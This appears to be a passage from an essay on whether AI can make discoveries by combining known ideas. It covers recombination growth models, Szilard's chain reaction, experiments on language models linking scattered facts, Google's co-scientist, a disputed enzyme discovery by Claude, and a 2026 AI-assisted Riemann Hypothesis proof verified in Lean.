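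Suppose the values of combinations follow an exponential distribution, so that the chance of one being worth more than *x* is e^(−*x*). After *K* tries, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*K*. Setting e^(−*x*) equal to 1/*K* gives a best value of roughly *x* = ln *K*. A thousand tries give a best value of about 6.9, and each further thousandfold increase in tries adds the same amount, so a million give 13.8 and a billion give 20.7.

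With *N* ingredients, each of which can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^*N* possible recipes. The best value rises with the logarithm of that number, which is 0.69*N*, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but adds about 0.69 to the best value. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the best value also grows by about 2% a year. A very rapid increase in combinations therefore produces steady growth, which is roughly what rich countries have had for a century.

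This result depends on how common extremely good combinations are. Charles Jones worked out several cases, shown here without their constants:

| How the values are distributed | Best of *K* grows like | Result if *K* = 2^*N* and *N* grows at a steady percentage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (great successes extremely rare) | ln(ln *K*) | The same amount is added each year, so percentage growth fades |
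| Normal | √(ln *K*) | Steady growth, at half the rate of *N* |
| Exponential | ln *K* | Steady growth, at the same rate as *N* |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln *K*) | Growth that keeps getting faster |
| Pareto (great successes fairly common) | *K*^(1/*β*) | Explosive growth |

A supporter of the superintelligence argument could say that the last two rows are closer to the truth. Charles Jones favours the middle of the table because the numbers of patents and scientific papers have risen greatly. If successful ideas were as large as the Pareto case implies, a constant flow of them would sustain steady growth. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because patent numbers also depend on the law and on companies' legal tactics. Songyuan Teng, a Yale economist who studies recombination in drug development, considers the evidence on this kind of growth thin.

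Growth could surge even in models where it is normally steady. In Charles Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows because the number of human researchers does. If AI systems could do researchers' work and multiplied much faster than people, growth would speed up for as long as they kept multiplying that fast.

The model also assumes that researchers have evaluated every possible recipe, even though 266 ingredients allow about 10^80 of them, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Clancy interprets this as a two-stage process in which people sort through the possibilities for free and then spend money only on the promising ones. If they had to pay to explore every combination, progress in the model would slow.

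### Choosing what to try

Sorting promising combinations from the rest matters even with only a thousand ideas, which can form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2) and 166,167,000 triples (1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6). If one triple in a million is useful, there are about 166 useful triples. A laboratory that tested one triple a day in random order would take about 2,700 years on average to find the first useful one, and about 455,000 years to test them all.

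Now suppose that someone can reject 99.9% of the useless triples without testing them, and never rejects a useful one. About 166,000 candidates remain. One laboratory would still need 455 years to test them all, but it could expect its first success in under three years, and a hundred laboratories could test them all in less than five. Better judgement speeds up the search as much as having a thousand times as many laboratories would. Greater intelligence is supposed to supply this judgement, which is why the quality of thought matters so much more to this premise than the number of ideas.

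The example also shows how good the judgement has to be. Even after someone correctly rejects 99.9% of the bad candidates, only about one in a thousand of the rest is useful. If each test were a clinical trial that took two years and cost millions of dollars, finding the useful ones would still be hopeless. But a computer that could test a million candidates a second could check all 166 million triples in under three minutes, without any judgement. Mathematics is closer to the second case than medicine is, because a computer can check a finished proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier used a computer to check a proof of the four colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ.

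The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that good judgement works by never considering most of the possibilities. In a passage Clancy quotes, he wrote that to invent is to choose, but that the useless combinations "do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor". A good theory can have this effect by eliminating whole classes of candidates at once. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials as filaments for his light bulb. Someone with a modern knowledge of the elements would turn almost immediately to tungsten, which has the highest melting point of any metal. They would still need a way to draw this brittle metal into fine, flexible wire, which nobody worked out until around 1910.

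Clancy describes a model by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers become worse at searching as the number of possible combinations grows. The economists argue that any AI, however good, would eventually have too many ideas to search their combinations efficiently. As an example of the scale, the American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed classes, which could form about 10^45,181 combinations.

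That number is less of an obstacle than it looks, because nobody needs to search all the combinations and useful inventions often join only a few main ideas. There are about 560 trillion ways to choose three classes out of 150,000, which is still far too many to test but few enough for judgement to make a difference. Agrawal and his colleagues accept that AI could speed up innovation for some time. They also point out that AI can help by telling researchers about solutions that already exist in other fields. This is close to what Swanson did for magnesium, and it doesn't require searching a huge number of combinations.

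### Szilard's chain reaction

People who warn about sudden advances often mention the physicist Leo Szilard. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and, by his own later account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a London street.

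Nearly everything Szilard combined was public. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. Because it has no electric charge, it can enter a nucleus without being pushed away. Chemists already understood chain reactions, in which each step sets off the next. Physicists also knew from measurements of atomic masses that nuclei hold enormous amounts of energy. Rutherford had good reason to be pessimistic about releasing this energy, because physicists were firing charged particles at atoms and nearly all of them missed. Szilard saw that if a nucleus released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep itself going. After 80 doublings, it would have reached about 10^24 nuclei, the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

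Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, or whether any would. He applied for patents in 1934 and considered beryllium and later indium, but could not raise the money to test every element. In December 1938, after his indium experiments failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split. In early 1939, teams in New York and Paris showed that the splitting released more neutrons. Szilard was on one of the New York teams. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile containing about 350 tonnes of graphite.

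The idea took an afternoon at most. It took five years from then to find the right element and nine to make the reaction work, even with a wartime government paying for the last part. The case shows that combining known ideas can produce a powerful new one, and that a confident expert can quickly be proved wrong about what is possible. It doesn't show that an idea can become a capability without experiments.

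Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack objected in print that year that the nucleus might instead have broken into several large pieces. Physicists ignored her, partly because she offered no calculation or experiment to support the idea and it contradicted what they believed about nuclei. Someone who combined her suggestion with Szilard's idea of a chain reaction and the published masses of the elements could have concluded in 1934 that uranium was the first thing to test, which might have saved four years. They would still have needed an experiment to find out how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, because no theory of the time could predict the number, and with too few there would have been no chain reaction.

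## Tests of whether language models connect scattered facts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which have memorised most of what people have written, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and work out a cure from that. According to Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), Patel had received no good answers.

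His question directly challenges the premise about known ideas. If useful combinations were plentiful and wide reading were enough to find them, models should have found many by then.

### Answers to Patel

The Marginal Revolution post's writer joked in 2023 that models had probably made new connections and "we just haven't asked them", but was less sure two years later.

People also miss connections for a long time. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed that something similar happens in nature. This makes the models' missed connections less puzzling and suggests that knowing the facts is a small part of finding a way to combine them.

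Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, criticises developers for building "overly compliant helpers" that fill in the blanks between existing facts, according to a summary on Slashdot. He argues that a breakthrough requires someone to question accepted facts and ask something unexpected.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, points to two other differences between models and researchers. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own work. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and he knows of no such person who produced a major new idea. Researchers' minds also keep working in the background, which is why ideas come to them when they are doing something else, whereas a model computes only when someone gives it a task. He proposes a "daydreaming loop" to fill this gap:

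1. A program picks two pieces of knowledge at random from a store.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds good results to the store, where they can form further combinations.

The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. Gwern expects almost all the pairs to be useless. He guesses that this background search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight.

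The computation required may matter less than he thinks. The 112,805 terms in Wren's medical network form about 6.4 billion pairs. If a model used 1,500 tokens to consider each pair and judge the result, it would need about 9.5 trillion tokens, roughly what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI could generate in a day. The critic's errors are a bigger problem. If it approved one in 10,000 bad ideas, laboratories would receive about 640,000 of them.

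The software engineer Sean Goedecke built a rough version of the loop and had trouble with the first step, because a model asked repeatedly for a fact kept returning the same small set. He ended up asking Claude Opus for twenty facts at a time, one discipline after another, and combining the lists by hand. The loop then produced a few ideas that seemed promising and were new to him, though specialists may already have known them. He has since abandoned the project, at least for now.

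By late 2026, Patel's wording was out of date, because AI systems had helped to prove famous theorems. But in those cases people had chosen the problem and then applied a lot of computing power to it. Patel was asking about connections that a well-read mind would simply notice, such as one that leads to a medical cure. There is still little evidence of AI systems making connections of that kind.

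### Hidden facts in training data

Several groups have run controlled experiments to test whether language models can connect facts. Some test out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts spread through its training data without being given those facts in its prompt.

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models can connect scattered facts in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one of their five tasks, they further trained an existing model on statements that gave the distances between various known cities and an unnamed city, identified only by a code number. One distance places the unnamed city on a circle around a known one, a second leaves at most two possible locations, and a third usually identifies the right one. The researchers then asked about the city without showing the model any distances or letting it write out its reasoning. The model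 could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer further questions.

In another task, the researchers trained models on the results of single coin flips, and the models could then say whether the coin was biased. In a third, they used pairs of numbers produced by a hidden function. A model trained on pairs such as 2 → 7 and 5 → 16 might state that the rule is 3*x* + 1 and work backwards from 16 to 5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, did not always succeed, and GPT-3.5, the weaker one, had more trouble with complicated patterns.

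Later research made the result look more worrying but less like reasoning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless details of Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, such as a love of Wagner, none of which identified him. The model began to answer as if it were Hitler, so it had evidently put the details together. The same year, Atticus Wang and colleagues studied the internal workings of models that had passed tests of this kind. In many cases, the extra training had changed the model's internal state in nearly the same way whatever the question, pushing it towards one general concept. This could produce the right answer without step-by-step inference from the separate facts.

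The task was also easier than most scientific recombination. Every statement about the hidden city used the same code number, which made the related facts easy to group, whereas researchers in different fields often use different names for the same thing. The model had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to work out that the code number referred to it.

### Two-step questions

Answering the question "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" requires connecting two facts. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model may know both and still answer incorrectly if it has to reply immediately.

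Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans studied this failure in 2024 by teaching models invented facts, so that the models could not have seen the answers before. One document might say who a fictional person had married, and another where that spouse was born. The models learned both facts, and could work out where the person's spouse was born if they wrote down their reasoning. If they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance unless both facts had appeared in the same document during training, or in the question itself.

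The likely reason is that a model passes each token through a fixed series of layers and must retrieve the first fact before it can look up the second. By then, it may already be past the layers where the second fact was available. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this explanation in 2024 by copying a model's internal state from a later layer back to an earlier one, so that it could try again to look up the second fact. In up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Writing down the intermediate step has much the same effect, because the model then processes that text starting from the first layer.

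Models have done better in more recent tests. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Balesni and his colleagues reported that models could combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training, without writing out their reasoning. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested models on facts they already knew. GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10% of the two-step questions correctly without writing anything first. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in late 2025, correctly answered 60% of them and 34% of the three-step questions. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. This limit matters little for research, because the leading models now write at length before answering.

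A model can also learn a fact in one direction only. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, when given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A model that has learned that fish oil thins blood might therefore fail to name fish oil when asked what thins blood, which was the direction Swanson needed.

All these questions also leave out the hardest part of discovery, which is working out which facts to connect. A question about where someone's spouse was born specifies the two facts to find. Swanson had no such question to start from, because anyone who could ask whether fish oil helped Raynaud's by thinning the blood would already have made the discovery. He had to work out that the thickness of the blood was the property worth following from one literature to the other.

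### Research ideas before and after the work

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford compared AI-generated research ideas with those of experts. They asked 49 researchers who study how computers process language to each write an idea on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. The team put all the ideas into a similar style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' 4.84. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but the difference could be due to chance.

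The comparison favored the AI in one respect, since most of the experts had thought of their ideas on the spot and probably kept their best ones for themselves. Despite its broad training, the AI also repeated itself a great deal. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were clearly different from one another.

In a follow-up published in 2025, the Stanford team had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours on it and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing which ideas came from the AI. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures. An idea can seem original in a proposal because specialists already saw why it wouldn't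 work and never wrote about it.

Some of the ideas that seemed new also came from earlier work. In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or took a large part from earlier work. Reviewers who aren't looking for copying can easily miss it, especially when the copied version uses different terms.

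These trials used ideas from models that are now two years old, so current models may well score better. But the fall in scores casts doubt on any claim based on experts being impressed by an AI's untested ideas, however good the model is.

### Searching the medical literature

Swanson's cases are no longer much use for testing language models, because the models have been trained on text about them. A model that suggests fish oil for Raynaud's may just be repeating Swanson's published hypothesis.

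SKiM-GPT, a tool described in a paper of January 2026, uses a language model for the judgement that Swanson thought needed a person. An older program first finds terms that are linked through an intermediate term. SKiM-GPT then retrieves abstracts of papers about those terms, discards the irrelevant ones, and has a language model score how well the rest support the user's hypothesis. It shows the abstracts and the reasons for the score so that a biologist can check them. On 14 hypotheses about diseases, genes and drugs, its scores agreed closely with those of four biologists, which is encouraging because this step used to take experts a great deal of time. But the test only measured agreement about what published papers support, and didn't examine whether the tool can help find something new that turns out to be true.

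Software that is not a language model produced a stronger medical result. David Fajgenbaum and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used it to score about 4,000 existing drugs as possible treatments for a form of Castleman disease, a rare and sometimes fatal immune disorder, and adalimumab, an arthritis drug, ranked first. In 2025 the team reported that a patient who had run out of other options had been in remission for almost two years after taking it. This is very close to the cure that Patel imagined, although the evidence so far comes from one patient.

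### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, while others criticise those hypotheses. The agents then compare the hypotheses in pairs in a tournament and revise the winners.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked the co-scientist how certain small pieces of DNA could turn up in very different species of bacteria, a question his group had spent years answering. These pieces spread between bacteria inside protein shells, but the shells lack the tails they need to enter a cell. In unpublished work, his group had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which species they can enter. After two days, the co-scientist proposed the same answer as its top hypothesis. Penadés was so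 surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

*New Scientist* later reported that the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper in which the group had already described how these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought that the shells could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The missing step was that a shell could leave the cell and pick up a tail elsewhere. Penadés said that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

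If he is right, this was real recombination, since no single paper contained the answer. But the step was small, because Penadés had chosen a question that he knew had an answer, and the 2023 paper pointed to the right part of it. Another of the co-scientist's reported successes was a set of drugs for liver scarring. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told the magazine that these drugs were already well known to act against scarring and that the result was not new.

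The system gave Penadés four other hypotheses, one of which his group had never considered, and the group began to work on it. This suggestion was untested and got less attention than the system's correct answer, but it is a more promising sign because it could not have come from the group's unpublished results.

### The disputed enzymes

Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which make DNA copies of RNA, and biologists use such enzymes as tools.

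About 950 AI agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to the 20 most promising, according to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. One agent noticed a strange pattern in the DNA of jumbo phages, which are very large viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that the gene for the reverse transcriptase is accompanied by a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. They named these enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases (ARTs). The row of repeats resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what ARTs do.

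According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that doesn't code for a protein. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats and propose that they form one system with the enzyme and the partner gene.

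Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group also identified the repeated RNA genes more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published these findings but had shared them with Claude, including in drafts of his dissertation and a paper. Messages and other records that reporters reviewed seem to confirm that he used Claude extensively in this research.

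Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

Mestre accepts that he can't prove Anthropic used his work. In an email to CNN, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he gave two possible explanations. Either his material had somehow entered the model's training, or Anthropic's scientists had more prior knowledge and gave more direction than "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second more plausible. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he goes further and suggests that the scientists may have guided Claude with data they had already processed.

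Anthropic's strongest evidence is its record of what the agents did. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude recognised the repeats while reading DNA sequences directly, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that Claude noticed the pattern in the data, but it can't show whether something in its training had made this kind of virus seem worth a closer look. The scientists also gave the agents five example enzymes to start from and did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

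Mestre found it striking that Claude had used the same 2022 data on viral RNA that his group had analysed. This is weak evidence of copying, because anyone checking whether a jumbo phage makes these RNAs would look for an experiment that had measured them. Independent discovery is also common in a busy field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had separately described a similar but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told reporters that many people in the field already knew about Mestre's enzymes. Knowledge of them could therefore have spread by word of mouth, though nobody has shown that it reached Anthropic.

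Even if Claude worked entirely independently, its task was rather different from Swanson's. Claude found an oddity in raw data that few people had examined closely, whereas Swanson connected conclusions that others had already written down. Finkelstein calls Claude's task a "needle in a haystack" search and thinks AI is much better at it than at imaginative breakthroughs.

### Telling a new connection from a retrieved one

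A result can be new to the world, new to the published literature, or new to the AI that produced it. If Mestre's account is right, ARTs were not new to the world, though the complete system seems to have been new to the literature. Most of the dispute is about whether it was new to Claude, and the same question arises for any AI discovery that someone else may have made first.

The obvious check is to search for earlier versions of the idea, including those that use different terms or appear where scientists rarely look, such as in patents and dissertations. Patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so the enzymes in the 2023 filing may have been publicly described well before Anthropic's search, even if the repeats were not.

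A second check is to question the model before it starts work, without letting it search. A model that can already state the conclusion is probably remembering it, but one that can't may still have the knowledge in a form that the question didn't bring out, as with GPT-4 and the celebrities' parents.

A more decisive check would be to run the same prompts on a version of Claude whose training data ended before Mestre's group shared the repeats with it. If that version found ARTs, Mestre's drafts could not have been the source. Failure might only mean that older models are weaker. This check wouldn't rule out guidance from Anthropic's scientists, which outsiders could judge only from the full prompts and transcripts.

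Researchers can also ask models to predict results that had not been published when the models were trained. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024. They showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a recent paper's summary, one with the result altered, and asked which was real. The models chose correctly 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The team looked for signs that the models had memorised the summaries and found none. Models can evidently extract patterns from thousands of scattered studies that help to predict new results, though choosing between two results is much easier than proposing the experiment.

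Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view of what intelligence can do with existing knowledge, provided that nothing written later was in the training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model.

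## Mathematical proofs assembled by AI in 2026

In 2026 AI systems helped to produce a series of major proofs. The most famous, of the Riemann Hypothesis, joined ideas from distant parts of mathematics, which makes it the best single case so far for the premise that AI can assemble powerful capabilities from known ideas. Mathematicians can settle a result on a computer, because a theorem is true if every step of its proof is valid, whereas biologists will need laboratory work to find out what the enzymes that Claude found do.

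### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians later adopted it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A user states a theorem and supplies a proof, often with help from other software. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. The check is the same however careless the author was, so if a language model gets 99 of 100 attempts wrong, the kernel rejects those 99, and the one it accepts is as sound as a great mathematician's proof.

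Until recently, writing formal proofs was very slow. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even when all the concepts in it have already been formalised. In December 2020 the Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze publicly asked Lean users to check a theorem of his that he was not entirely sure of. "Better be sure it's correct," he wrote, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reported. The Lean users confirmed the theorem about six months later.

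The kernel can't tell whether the theorem in the file is the one people meant. The Riemann Hypothesis is a good example of how this could go wrong. It concerns the zeta function, which textbooks introduce as the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

This sum converges only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the hypothesis is about the function's extension to other values of *s*. Lean's library assigns 0 to infinite sums that don't converge, so someone who typed in the textbook sum would define a function that equals 0 at all those other values. An AI could disprove that version of the hypothesis in a few lines, and the kernel would accept the result.

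Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they defined the Riemann zeta function and stated the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library most Lean users rely on. In their version, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. They wrote it long before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit one.

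### What the hypothesis says about primes

The Riemann zeta function's zeros at the negative even integers are called trivial. There are infinitely many others, and an online database lists more than 103 billion of them, all with real part 1/2, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026). A finite list cannot prove that the remaining zeros also have real part 1/2.

The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and an estimate by Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate for primes up to *x* is less than √*x* · ln *x* / 8π when *x* is above about 2,700. This limit is about 550 for primes up to a million and about 1.1 million for primes up to a trillion, of which there are 37.6 billion.

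The generalised hypothesis is the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These describe sequences of primes such as 3, 7, 11, 19, which all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

### The ideas that the proof joined

In August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude try to solve the problem. It failed but improved a related bound, and two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

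The successful attempt began on 6 October, according to the timeline in the note that Alpöge later published. Its first entry is a determinant modelled on the work of Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov had found a simpler proof of a statement that resembles the Riemann Hypothesis but concerns equations in finite number systems, such as the remainders left on division by 7. His method limits how many solutions an equation can have:

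1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, many times over. For example, (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times at 2.
2. Show that the polynomial is not zero everywhere. It can then have no more zeros than its degree, counting repeats.
3. Divide the degree by the number of repeats. If the degree is 1,000 and each solution is a zero ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions.

Without the repeats, the same polynomial would allow 1,000 solutions. Stepanov used derivatives to show that zeros repeat, since a polynomial and its derivative are both zero at a repeated zero. The analogy with ordinary whole numbers had always failed at this step, because there is no obvious way to differentiate a number like 12.

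Divisibility can similarly show that a number is zero. A whole number divisible by both 2^10 and 3^10 must be either zero or at least 6^10, which is about 60 million, so if it is shown to be less than 60 million, it must be zero. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since analysed the proof, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* lists this conflict between high divisibility and limited size among the proof's central ideas.

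Alpöge's entry for 9 October describes a source of high divisibility in elliptic curves with complex multiplication. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*, together with a rule for adding two solutions to get a third. This curve has an extra symmetry, called complex multiplication, that turns each solution (*x*, *y*) into another solution (−*x*, *iy*), where *i* is the square root of −1. In number systems that include *i*, the prime 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), but 3 and 7 don't factor, and mathematicians call such primes inert. Alpöge notes that for an inert prime *p*, differentiating a certain function on the curve *a* times and rescaling gives a number divisible by roughly *p*^(*a*/*p*). For *p* = 7 and *a* = 7,000, that is about 7^1,000.

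The function is a theta function. The simplest theta function is 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the square numbers. Theta functions have many hidden symmetries, and a theta lift uses a theta function to turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Each lift in the proof corresponds to one more repeat of a zero in Stepanov's method. Alpöge credits Claude with the suggestion to chain √*X* lifts together for a sum over primes up to *X*, which is a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. He expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

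The proof's main ingredients were all public. Mathematicians have studied complex multiplication since the nineteenth century and theta lifts for about fifty years. One very recent ingredient came from AI. Alpöge writes that he recognised an argument among OpenAI's mathematical results as Stepanov's method without the repeats. But he also describes some of the ideas he and Claude used as new, and the Lean community expects mathematicians to spend time explaining the "new ideas in this proof". The case therefore suggests that the proof came mainly, though probably not entirely, from recombining known ideas.

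### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge had hoped since he was a student to work on this problem and had spent years learning any tool that might help. He says he chose the two ideas to combine, which had appeared together in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right situation to use them in. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Much of the later argument uses automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) on large groups, a subject he says he has little mastery of.

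Only he can describe the collaboration from the inside, and even he relied on Claude to compile the timeline. He warns that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense", so it would be unwise to put a percentage on either contribution. Nobody has shown that Claude would have found the proof without an expert to steer it, and the August attempt suggests that the version used then would not have. Still, the final argument went beyond what its human author could follow at the time, unlike in the case of Google's AI co-scientist and the viral tails.

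The breakthrough came late on Sunday 15 November, and the timeline's last entry, dated the next day, is "GRH", for Generalised Riemann Hypothesis. The main work had taken six weeks.

### Certified in a day

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and 14 compressed archives of Lean code on his website. The archives contained 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. If he and Claude wrote all of it after 6 October, they averaged about 386,000 lines a day.

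He published no conventional paper. In the note he said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the document as long as he could because he finds big numbers funny. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

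On 21 November, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its library certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and found them identical.
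4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Mint reported that two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected the checks.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of his checks. One checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A third stopped on five files that exceeded its step limit, then passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. He also found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein repeated the checks in Waterloo and found no errors.

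The proof could be wrong only if several independent programs shared a flaw that let it pass, or if the experts misread Mathlib's statement, and both are very unlikely. However, the certificate doesn't cover everything that mathematicians call a Riemann hypothesis. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, notes that the generalised result applies to Dirichlet L-functions and doesn't automatically extend to wider classes.

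The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a solution must be suitably published, then at least two years must pass and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says it wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era".

### From 17 million lines to six pages

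Alpöge predicted that others would soon simplify the argument. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter than the original. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Root.cz reports that the short version keeps the five main theorems and has passed independent checks. Much of the original code was evidently unnecessary, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is.

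Rubinstein then explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Two longer reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language followed. One is 1,687 pages long, and the other, by Bartosz Naskręcki, is 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no human has yet completed an independent review of either.

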